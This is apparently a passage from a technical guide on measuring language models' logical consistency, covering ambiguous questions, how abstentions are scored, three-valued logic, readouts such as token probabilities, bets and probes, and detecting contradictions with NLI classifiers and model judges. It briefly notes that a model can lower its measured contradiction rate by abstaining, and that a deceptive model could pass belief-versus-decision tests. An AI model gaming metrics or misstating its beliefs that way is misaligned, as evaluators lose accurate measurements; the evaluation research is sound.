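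Huang and colleagues then had a model rewrite the flagged questions to make them precise. GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 34.6% to 51.8%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on TriviaQA fell by 1.6 points. They call this an upper bound because the rewriting model could see the answer key. Without the key, it couldn't have told which reading of the question in their title was intended. The key gives Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is reasonable if "the championship" means English football's second division.

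Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, paired 653 questions about images from Korean online communities with explicit rewrites. The rewrites alone raised models' scores by 8 to 22 points.

Ambiguous questions produce false violations in consistency tests. If each question has two readings with opposite answers and the model picks a reading at random each time, it will answer half of the negation pairs inconsistently, even though every answer is correct under the reading it picked.

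Testers can't rely on a model to point out that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from *AmbigQA*, 575 of them ambiguous. When they asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. The title slightly overstates what the models knew, though, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. When they asked the question itself, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026 standards.

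### Recognising and sorting abstentions

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tests whether models abstain when they should. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, in six overlapping groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. One question is how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight stated. The benchmark does not focus on policy refusals.

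Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. When they should have abstained, two models finetuned for reasoning did so 24% less on average than the versions without that training. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

They used a small language model to label abstentions, and its labels were right for 88% of a hand-labelled sample. A consistency test compares pairs of answers, so it needs two labels per pair. If the errors were independent, both labels would be right in only about 77% of pairs. Their definition of abstention is also too broad for a consistency test, because it includes answers with caveats. "Probably yes, but it depends on the dose" could count as an abstention, yet it leans towards yes and could contradict another answer.

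Sorting abstentions by cause can greatly change a result. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models abandon an answer when a user pushes back. When the user said that the model's friends disagreed, some models replied that they had no friends, and the initial grading counted these replies as abandoned answers. In a second pass, between 50% and 99% of the answers that had seemed abandoned, depending on the model, turned out to be objections to the premise.

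The tester can make replies easier to sort by offering separate options for uncertainty and refusal. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) offered "Depends / Unsure" and "Prefer not to answer" alongside yes and no. Some replies still could not be classified. In one, the model went through all four options, and under the last it called the statement false and added that it preferred not to answer. A sensible rule is to record such replies as unusable and report how many there were.

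### Four ways to score an abstention

Suppose a test has 100 negation pairs. The model answers both sides of 60 pairs and contradicts itself in 6 of them. In the other 40, it abstains on at least one side.

| Treatment of the 40 pairs | Violation rate | What it assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 6/60 = 10% | Contradictions would be as common as in the other 60 |
| Count them as consistent | 6/100 = 6% | There would be none |
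| Count them as violations | 46/100 = 46% | Every pair would be a contradiction |
| Leave them undetermined | 6% to 46% | Nothing |

**Coverage** is the share of applicable pairs in which the model gives a definite answer to both items, here 60%. If c is the coverage and r is the violation rate among the answered pairs, the violation rate over all applicable pairs lies between c × r and 1 − c × (1 − r).

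Dropping the pairs is convenient, but it probably makes the model look more consistent than it is, since models presumably abstain more on questions where they are also more likely to contradict themselves. A model can also lower its measured contradiction rate by abstaining more. If a second model gives the same answers as the first but declines 20 more pairs, including five of the six contradictions, its rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, although it hasn't corrected any answers. Counting abstentions as consistent lowers the rate further, to 1%. Only the undetermined range, now 1% to 61%, shows that the tester has learned less.

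For this reason, testers should always report a violation rate with its coverage. A rate of 2.5% at 40% coverage isn't obviously better than 10% at 60% coverage. The tester can also compare the models on the pairs that both answered. Here, both models answered 40 pairs and each contradicted itself on one, so they tie.

Counting abstentions as violations prevents a model from avoiding violations by not answering, but it also penalizes a model for declining a question that has no answer. It is better to handle abstentions according to their cause. If the question is unclear, the tester should repair it or remove it for every model, as with an invalid constraint. An answer of "I don't know" should lower the coverage figure. Policy refusals lower coverage too, but the tester should count them separately because they don't show what the model would have answered.

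In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) asked models, in separate prompts, whether they could verify a claim and whether they could refute it. They kept only the cases where the model answered yes to exactly one question. Macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights true and false claims equally, rose by about 6 points compared with a plain true-or-false question, but coverage (the share of cases kept) fell from 100% to between 50% and 59%.

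The abstention count combines two different results. A model can report that it can neither verify nor refute a claim ("neither"), or that it can do both ("both"). The larger models gave "neither" for about 11% of the claims and "both" for about 30%. A system that has to avoid mistakes can reasonably withhold an answer in either case. In a consistency test, however, "both" is a contradiction, and counting it as an abstention hides the main finding. On one benchmark, the GPT models gave "both" for 59.0% of claims and "neither" for 0.1%, while the Claude models gave "both" for 19.6% and "neither" for 30.4%. Coverage, the share of claims on which the models did not abstain, was fairly similar, at about 41% for GPT and 50% for Claude.

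### Rules with a third truth value

Instead of dropping abstentions, the tester can give them a truth value of their own. In a logic devised by Stephen Kleene, true is 1, false is 0 and undetermined is ½. *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016), which uses ½ for borderline cases of vague words, states the rules. The value of "not A" is 1 − v(A), the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values, and the value of "A or B" is the larger. "If A then B" amounts to "not A, or B", so

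v(if A then B) = max(1 − v(A), v(B))

If either answer in a negation pair is missing, the result is ½, which agrees with the truth table in *Belief revision and 3-valued logics* (2019).

| Constraint | Answers | Result | Does "I can't tell" clash with the other answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / not A | yes, no | 1 | |
| A / not A | yes, yes or no, no | 0 | |
| A / not A | can't tell, yes or no | ½ | Yes |
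| A / not A | can't tell, can't tell | ½ | No |
| A implies B | yes, no | 0 | |
| A implies B | yes, can't tell | ½ | Yes |
| A implies B | can't tell, no | ½ | Yes |
| A implies B | can't tell, can't tell | ½ | No |
| A implies B | can't tell, yes | 1 | No |
| A implies B | no, can't tell | 1 | No |

The last column concerns a conflict that Kleene's values don't capture. If a model says it can't tell whether an albatross is a bird but is certain that "an albatross is not a bird" is false, its second answer also answers the first question. Suppose a coherent respondent says yes to statements it considers at least 90% likely, no to those it considers at most 10% likely, and "I can't tell" to the rest. It will never abstain on a statement while answering its negation, or the reverse. If it gives a statement a probability of 95%, it gives the negation 5% and answers both questions. With probabilities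 of 60% and 40%, it answers neither.

If a model says it doesn't know the answer to one question but gives that answer confidently when asked another, the two responses seem to conflict. There is no conflict if the model declined for policy reasons, understood the two questions differently, or looked something up in between. Near a threshold, the difference may be sampling noise. Even a real conflict doesn't prove that the model is wrong about the subject, since the confident answer may be right and only the claim not to know false. The tester should therefore count these conflicts separately from violations.

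Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar within single replies, where models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. The questions had no definite answer, so reasoning should not have removed the doubt.

Kleene's rules can give odd results when the same claim occurs twice in a sentence. If "it will rain tomorrow" has the value ½, so does "it will rain tomorrow or it won't", although the second sentence is certainly true. *K3, L3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE* (2017), an overview of Kleene's logic and related ones, notes this problem. It also describes a logic that reads the middle value as "both true and false" instead of "neither". A tester who uses ½ for "I don't know" should still expect a model to answer yes to the second sentence, and shouldn't also use ½ for contradictory answers.

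### Forced choice or permitted abstention

Forcing the model to say yes or no ensures that every question gets an answer, so the model cannot improve its score by declining. It also suits tests of models whose answers go straight into software that accepts only yes or no.

When models are allowed to abstain, how often they do so is hard to standardise because it varies with the conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that a confident earlier reply in the conversation lowered one model's abstention rate by 31.9 points, while an insistent user raised another's by 41.3. Models may also ignore the option to abstain. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models never chose "none of the above" when a problem had a solution. When it had none, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and a Claude 4.5 model only 3%. *Language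 Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had earlier found a strong bias against the same option.

The argument against forcing a model to pick an option is that doing so can create the beliefs it is meant to measure. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave ten models a political questionnaire without the usual instruction to pick an option. Four of them, including three GPT models, gave no valid answers. In 95% of the invalid replies that the researchers annotated, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion.

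Forcing a model to answer questions it has no information about also adds contradictions, and their number depends on how it guesses. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose the model has no information about the 40 it declined. If it guesses at random, it will contradict itself in about 20 of them, for a total of 26%. If it always answers no to these questions, the total is 46%. If it guesses on the first question in each pair and answers the second consistently, the total is 6%. Forcing answers replaces the range with a single number, but that number partly reflects how the model guesses.

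The best compromise is to let the model abstain first, then force an answer only where it abstained. For the first step, *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "Equal" and "Depends" as options to a set of moral dilemmas, left those replies out of its rankings and reported their frequency separately. In the example, the tester would report 10% at 60% coverage and, separately, the contradictions that forced answers produced in the other 40 pairs.

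## How the answer is read out of the model

Even with valid constraints and clear questions, the tester has to turn the model's output into a belief. There are at least seven ways to do this, and a model can look consistent under one and contradictory under another. In one model, changing only the method reversed the direction of the errors.

| Readout | What the tester records | What it assumes |
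|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | Probability that the reply starts with "yes" | The reply starts with the answer |
| Multiple choice | The option picked, or the probability of each option letter | Order and lettering don't matter |
| Stated probability | A number the model writes | The model can express its uncertainty as a number |
| Free text | A written reply, which a person or a judge classifies | The classification is right |
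| Share of repeated samples | How often "yes" comes up in n runs | Frequency matches degree of belief |
| Choice or bet | An action under stated payoffs | The model acts on those payoffs |
| Probe | Output of a classifier trained on internal activations | The classifier has learned the belief and not something that goes with it |

### Token probabilities

Li and colleagues give a full recipe for the first-token readout. They put the case and the question into the model's chat format, with the instruction to answer in one word, yes or no. Then they requested the 100 most likely next tokens with their probabilities. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens, so they ignored spaces and capitals and added up the matching ones. The last step is **renormalisation**, which divides by the total for both answers:

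p(yes) = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

Suppose the model gives the variants of "yes" a total probability of 0.56 and the variants of "no" 0.24. The remaining 0.20 goes to other openings, such as "The" or "Based". The combined probability of yes and no, 0.80, is called the **mass** of the readout, and the renormalised probability of yes is 0.56/0.80 = 0.70.

Without renormalisation, a coherent model would fail a negation test. If it gave 0.56 to yes and 0.24 to no, and the reverse for the negated question, the two yes probabilities would sum to 0.80 instead of 1. Renormalisation changes them to 0.70 and 0.30, but it assumes that the other replies would split between yes and no in the same proportion. This assumption hardly matters when yes and no have a combined probability of 0.97. It matters much more when yes has 0.035 and no has 0.015, which also gives 70% for yes, because 95% of replies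 would have started some other way.

In the study by Li and colleagues, the median mass was 0.968. It fell below 0.8 for only 1.5% of the questions about whether a label applied or did not apply, but for 29.8% of those about whether one of two labels applied. When they excluded the low-mass readouts, the measured violation on the two-label questions fell from 0.343 to 0.278. A tester should therefore record the mass for every question and repeat the analysis without the low-mass readouts.

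Restricted access makes this harder. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's programming interface returned at most five tokens per position and that Gemini returned none. It also warns that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment.

If a model reasons before it answers, the tester usually can't learn anything about the answer from the first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When the researchers forced it to start with much less likely tokens, it solved almost as many problems.

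The tester can instead wait until the reasoning ends and read the probability at the final answer. That probability is conditional on one particular chain of reasoning, r, and another run would produce a different one. The belief before reasoning is an average over all of them:

p(yes) = Σ P(r) × p(yes | r)

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the chain of reasoning before it. For each of 30 cases in three subject areas, they sampled five chains from a model and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between chains. Li and colleagues avoided this source of variation by switching reasoning off, so their results apply only to the model in that mode.

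For multiple-choice questions, the tester reads the probability of each option letter. The tester also has to control the order of the options and whether the space before the letter belongs to the prompt or to the answer token. A 2025 paper about this space shares the title *Mind the Gap* with the study of moral dilemmas.

*JET* (2026) scores the text of each option instead of its letter, using the probability of each token in the option given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives long options low scores just because they contain more tokens. Averaging the log-probabilities per token corrects for length, but the averages are not probabilities of the options, so they must be renormalised again before they can be used in a coherence test.

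### Numbers, samples and bets

The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state a probability. This works with closed models, and the model can reason before answering. However, the answers tend to be coarse. Li and colleagues collected 960 stated probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight different values, with 0.05 and 0.95 making up 70% of them. Coarse answers make perfect coherence easy, since 0.05 and 0.95 sum to 1, but they also make the failures large. If a model gives 0.95 to both a claim and its negation, the two probabilities sum to 1.9, which is 0.9 too high.

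Free-text answers restrict the model least and are closest to ordinary use. They are difficult to score because a judge has to decide what each reply means and whether two replies conflict.

The tester can also send the prompt repeatedly and use the share of yes answers. Sampling error is considerable with few runs. If the true share is 50%, the standard error for 16 runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 12.5 percentage points. More runs reduce this error, but they don't make the share a degree of belief. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three rival labels, and answers yes only when a statement's probability is above 50%. It will answer no every time when asked about each label separately. The three shares of yes answers will sum to 0, although the probabilities sum to 1.

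Bets reveal a degree of belief without asking for one. If a bet gains r points when an event happens and loses 1 point when it doesn't, its expected value is p × r − (1 − p), which is positive when

p > 1 / (r + 1)

A single decision gives only a bound on the model's probability. A model that accepts a bet at 9 to 1 but declines it at 4 to 1 behaves as if its probability is between 10% and 20%. This inference assumes that the model acts to maximise points, and a cautious model could decline good bets without assigning a lower probability.

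### Opposite errors from one model

Li and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of readouts on logically linked questions. They used 160 cases, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 cases, the labels described how one sentence relates to another (entailment, neutral or contradiction). In the other 60, they described which answer to a research question was supported by passages from a medical paper (yes, no or inconclusive).

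Each case had ten questions. For every label X, the researchers asked whether it was true that the label is X, that it is not X, and that it is either Y or Z. The tenth question asked which label applies. Write s, n and d for the probability of yes to the first three forms and c for the probability of X in the last one. Coherence requires

s + n = 1, s + d = 1, d = n, s = c

and the three values of s must sum to 1.

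They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a closed **typed-decision model** from the company TypeSafe. A typed-decision model returns a probability for a declared question instead of text. The table shows the results for the 480 negation pairs.

| | Average size of s + n − 1 | Average with sign | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 | 47 |
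| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 | 31 |

The 196 double rejections therefore result from the first-token readout. The same model's stated probabilities were contradictory in only 57 pairs, most of them double acceptances.

Locating these leanings doesn't require an answer key. Exactly one of three labels applies to each case, so coherent answers must average 1/3 over its three "is X" questions and 2/3 over the others, whichever label is right.

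| Average probability of yes | Is X | Is not X | Is Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.34 | 0.71 | not asked |
| Jev | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Qwen's first-token readout leans towards no on every form, and most strongly on the complements. The word "not" can't fully explain this, because the "Y or Z" questions don't contain it and did even worse. For the label "entailment", the readout averaged 0.11 for "is entailment" and 0.42 for "is not entailment", both on the no side of 0.5. The stated probabilities lean towards yes, mainly because they are too high for negated statements. Li and colleagues do not know what causes either leaning.

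Jev has a different fault: it gives slightly too much probability to single labels, so its three values of s sum to 1.14 on average. Asking only which label applies would not have revealed this, because Jev's probabilities for that question always sum to 1. The two formats also give different probabilities for individual labels, with an average difference of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's first-token readout. Rescaling the yes/no answers to sum to 1 does not remove the difference.

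Jev was much more coherent than Qwen, but the size of the gap depended on the readout. Jev's violation was less than a quarter of Qwen's with first-token probabilities and about half of Qwen's with stated probabilities. The first-token gap remained on 253 pairs where both systems gave similar probabilities to "is X", so it doesn't merely reflect how confident they were. It also remained when the researchers left out labels such as "contradiction", whose negation is a double negative. Variation between identical requests was far too small to explain the violations.

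The study used a single wording for each form and did not test paraphrases, which is an important gap. Even for Jev, the two ways of describing the complement of X differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation violation. Some of what the study counts as bad logic may therefore be sensitivity to wording.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen outputs

If readouts disagree this much, we can't simply take any single answer as the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy measurement of a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and check whether a single value of z can predict the model's other answers.

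The researchers collected 16 outputs for each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. One output was a stated probability, two were choices on five-point scales, and 13 were yes/no decisions. Some decisions came with a probability threshold, some with costs for each kind of error, and some were framed as bets.

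For the stated probability, the model equation is

a | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This means that the reported number varies around an average of z, and varies less when φ is large. For yes/no decision j, it is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The requirement that β is positive means that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model chooses the action half the time when logit(z) = −α/β. With β = 2 and α = 2.77, for example, that point is z = 0.2. The model would then act 94% of the time at z = 0.5 and 16% of the time at z = 0.1.

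Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and φ on training cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, where chance is 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the strongest models, the method even predicted decisions in a domain and a framing that were absent from the training cases. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

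For these models, a single stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together. This supports using one well-phrased question as a quick readout for strong models, but not for weak ones, whose stated probability was a considerably poorer summary.

It also gives little evidence about coherence. Because α is a free parameter, the equation can absorb any constant bias, so a readout that is always too close to no will still predict well if it ranks the cases correctly. Smolin and Wilder found such biases in weaker models, which often required a higher probability before acting when the problem was framed as a bet, although the payoffs were equivalent. All 16 outputs also concern the same event, so a model can do well even if its beliefs about different events are inconsistent with each other.

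### Elicited beliefs against decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test more directly whether a stated probability contains everything the model uses when it decides. They asked four models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose, rule out or defer. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

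Their first test looks for information that the number leaves out. Suppose a model puts two groups of patients at 30%, but diagnoses the illness more often in the group that really has it. Then its decisions contain something about the patients that the stated probability does not. In symbols, a truthful report p requires that the action a be independent of the true condition θ once p is known:

a ⊥ θ | p

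All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To see how much the failures mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true condition from the stated probability, with and without the decision. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Noise could account for part of this reduction. When the stated probability and the decision come from separate runs, each is an independent noisy measurement, and two measurements predict better than one even if both reflect the same belief.

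The second test checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on the fever task. The other six did not show a strict increase but were compatible with the requirement.

Yamin and colleagues show that passing both tests proves only that some roughly rational decision maker with the stated belief could have behaved the same way. The number may still not be the model's real belief, and they point out that a sophisticated deceiver could pass too. The first test also needs the true diagnoses, so it cannot replace a consistency test where nobody knows the answers.

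They also ran a coherence test, comparing each stated probability with the weighted average of the model's probabilities for subgroups of patients. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so a stated probability can guide a model's decisions even when it is inconsistent with the model's other probabilities.

### Probes against text answers

A **probe** bypasses the model's words. The tester runs the model on examples with known labels, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from them. In the usual linear version, the readout is

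s = σ(v · h)

where h is the list of activations, v is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half had one detail changed so that they didn't. The model answered yes every time, so its text answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. But a probe trained on other logical structures ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance).

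Much of this information was available without a probe. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The difference was generally smaller for invalid conclusions, but it favored "yes" in every case. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

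This model mostly said yes both to the question and to its negation, so a negation test would have made it look highly inconsistent. That result would have described its answers fairly, but it would have been a poor measure of how well the model could tell the conclusions apart.

Larger models had a different readout problem. With 8 billion parameters, the model was right 94% of the time when restricted to yes or no, but only 85% of the time when it wrote freely. Of its 1,200 free replies, 113 contained neither word. For this model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the token scores. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They also found that ten simple features of the visible answer text could match or beat probes on freely written answers, so a probe should be compared with such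 a baseline before anyone concludes that it detects more than the text shows.

Probes can also measure the wrong thing. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then kept the probe fixed while a simulated user replied. When the user just asked again, Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all its wrong answers, and the probe's score for those answers rose by 0.38. The rise was still 0.32 on questions the probe had not seen in training. The probe seems to have tracked the answer the model was keeping rather than whether that answer was correct. The result held for only one of the five other models.

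Tran compared the probe with three other confidence measures on the same conversations: the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, and a self-evaluation, which is the probability the model gave when asked whether its own answer was true. At first, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.56), while the other three measures scored about 0.85. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe and the likelihood fell to about 0.64, but the self-evaluation stayed at 0.86. Each measure is affected by different things in the conversation, so a "confidence" score depends heavily on which measure the tester chose.

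The choice of training examples can make it unclear what a probe has learned. If the model answers truthfully in all of them, the correct answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, and the probe may learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends including deceptive examples where labelled ones exist. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. It also reports that a probe trained on plain text still separated true from false statements in chat format, but the cut-off between them had shifted.

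### Inconsistent model or bad instrument

When two readouts disagree, the model may have no stable view, so that its answer depends on the format, or it may have a view that one readout distorts. The evidence supports each interpretation in different cases, and four checks help to tell them apart.

| Check | Points to a bad readout | Points to an inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test with a second readout | The violation disappears or changes direction | The same pairs fail in the same direction |
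| Correct the cut-off | Most violations disappear | Violations remain scattered |
| Add questions whose answers are in the prompt | The readout gets them wrong | The readout gets them right |
| Compare with decisions | Decisions fit another readout better | Decisions conflict in the same way |

On the first check, Qwen3.8-27B's errors seem to come at least partly from a bad readout, since they changed direction. The pairs that fail under both readouts are the most likely to be real contradictions.

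The second check needs no answer key. If a readout merely shifts every coherent belief by the same amount b on the logit scale, then

logit(s) + logit(n) = 2b

for every negation pair. The tester can estimate b from the average and see whether the pairs agree on it. For Qwen's first-token readout they do not. The average size of this sum was 1.85 for the label "neutral" but only 0.80 for "negative", so no single correction would repair it. (Li and colleagues cut off extreme probabilities before computing these figures, which makes them approximate.) A tester who corrects the cut-off this way has also used up the average violation and can then report only the scatter around it.

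The third check guards against the possibility, which both interpretations overlook, that the model had no belief until someone asked. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to choose one of ten items secretly and answer yes/no questions about it. After every turn, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which item the model had chosen. When the items were numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, although a judge found no contradictions in its visible replies. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a drifting internal goal. It's at least as plausible that the model never fixed a choice and made one up to fit the conversation each time. The choice stayed stable when it was written into the conversation, which suggests that asking in a copy could correctly identify a choice when there was one.

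Decisions are the most useful check for capable models, because stated probabilities predicted them well in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. But decisions aren't conclusive, because a decision is also a readout with its own framing effects.

Which readouts the tester needs depends on the claim. If software acts on first-token probabilities, incoherence in those probabilities is a practical fault whatever the model would have written in words, and the tester should use exactly that readout, with the same prompt and reasoning setting as the software. To claim that the model itself holds contradictory beliefs, the tester should find the contradiction under at least two readouts that don't share an obvious weakness, such as a stated probability and a set of bets.

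## Judging whether two written answers contradict each other

If a model answers in free text, the tester has to decide whether two answers can both be true. Suppose a tester asks in two different wordings how long a visa lasts, and the model answers "three months" and "90 days". A program that compares the strings would count these as a contradiction. Most people wouldn't, although an immigration lawyer might, because three months can be 92 days.

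### Extracting and aligning the claims

The tester splits each answer into separate claims, pairs up the claims about the same matter, and labels each pair as agreement, contradiction or neither. Suppose one answer is that a bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million, and the other is that it opened in 1934 and has eight lanes. The opening dates form a pair and contradict each other. The cost and the number of lanes each appear in only one answer, so the tester doesn't compare them.

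Nachshoni and colleagues used a language model to split each reply into distinct answers and list the pairs that the reply presented as conflicting. Their model judge's scores correlated with a human judge's at more than 0.62 on all four measures, but the two could still often disagree about single replies.

Carelessly splitting answers into separate claims can create contradictions that weren't in the answers. "Safe for adults" and "unsafe for infants" are compatible, but they become contradictory when shortened to "safe" and "unsafe", so each extracted claim has to keep its dates, conditions and hedges. Each claim also has to be kept with the question it answers, since naming two different cities is a contradiction if the question is where someone was born, but not if it is where they used to live.

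Short answers are already aligned, because the tester wrote the questions in pairs. For long answers, comparing every claim with every other soon takes a lot of computation. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025), a system for planting and finding contradictions in legal documents, therefore keeps only the five most similar candidates for each sentence. It measures similarity with **embeddings**, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

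Any contradiction that this filter removes cannot be detected later. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, searched Korean fire-safety regulations for the provisions needed to answer real questions. Two embedding models ranked only 49% and 54% of the relevant provisions in their top ten results, because provisions that depend on each other often use different words.

People also find it hard to spot contradictions. Reviewers who read whole LegalWiz documents noticed the planted contradictions in only 43% of cases. But when two annotators saw candidate pairs from the same document side by side, their labels agreed 96% of the time.

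### Four ways to compare two answers

The table gives a typical mistake for each method, though a particular system may get the example right.

| Method | Pair of answers | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | "12" / "a dozen" | Reports a difference |
| Embedding similarity | "It raises blood pressure" / "It lowers blood pressure" | Reports agreement |
| NLI classifier | "She worked in Lyon" / "She worked in Turin" | Reports a contradiction, although she may have worked in both |
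| Language-model judge | "He may take Alka-Seltzer" / "He must avoid aspirin" | Reports neither, if it doesn't know that Alka-Seltzer can contain aspirin |

Embedding similarity is useful for matching passages on the same subject, but not for labelling whether they contradict each other. It mostly measures what the answers are about, so no similarity threshold can reliably separate contradictory answers from answers that agree. Contradictory answers are nearly always about the same subject and often differ by a single word, so their embeddings are close, while answers that agree may share no words at all.

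NLI labels can depend on the order of the texts. Entailment does, so two answers mean the same thing only if each entails the other. Contradiction should not depend on order, since if A rules out B, then B rules out A. But the working definitions in NLI are often looser. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, told their judge to answer "contradiction" if the second text is most likely false given the first. A judge that follows this instruction literally would report a contradiction when "she buys a lottery ticket every week" is followed by "she won the jackpot", because someone who buys a ticket every week most likely has not won the jackpot. It would not report one if the order were reversed, because a jackpot winner quite likely does buy a ticket every week.

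A consistency test needs the stricter question of whether both answers could be true, which the LegalWiz prompt includes. Swapping the two texts doesn't change this question, but their order may still influence a judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that early work on language-model judges found position bias. The tester should therefore run every pair in both orders and send a pair to a person if its label changes.

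### What rigid matching does to a score

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are as sensitive to prompt wording as earlier work had claimed. The researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, putting each question in 12 prompt templates. They scored the results once with conventional methods, which extract an answer by fixed rules or compare the probabilities of the options, and once with a language-model judge that compared each written answer with the correct one.

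Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

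Part of this change arises because the conventional method for ARC-Challenge used option probabilities, while the judge used written answers. The comparison on NarrativeQA, which has free-text answers about stories, better isolates the effect of how answers are matched, and the correlation there rose from 0.59 to 0.87. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the correlation hardly changed, because the conventional scorer already used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. Matching by program therefore works well when answers have a standard form and the program can recognise equivalent ones.

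Stable accuracy does not show that a model answers consistently, because individual answers can change while gains and losses cancel out. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under 12 templates. The verdict, right or wrong, changed at least once for 14% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it changed for 48%. These figures can still understate inconsistency, because two different wrong answers receive the same verdict.

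### Classifiers against language-model judges

LegalWiz compared three contradiction detectors: an NLI classifier, GPT-4o as a judge, and a combination of both. It used synthetic documents describing the policies of an invented aerospace company. Human annotators labelled 100 candidate pairs from single documents and 306 pairs from different documents. Recall is the share of real contradictions that a detector flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real contradictions.

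| Detector | Recall, one document | Precision, one document | Recall, two documents | Precision, two documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 81.6% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 74.4% | 88.2% | 31.9% |
| Combination | 89.5% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 66.1% |

The percentages for single documents imply that 38 of the 100 pairs were real contradictions. The NLI classifier flagged 83 pairs, 52 of them wrongly. A tester who counted every flag as a violation would have reported more than twice the true number.

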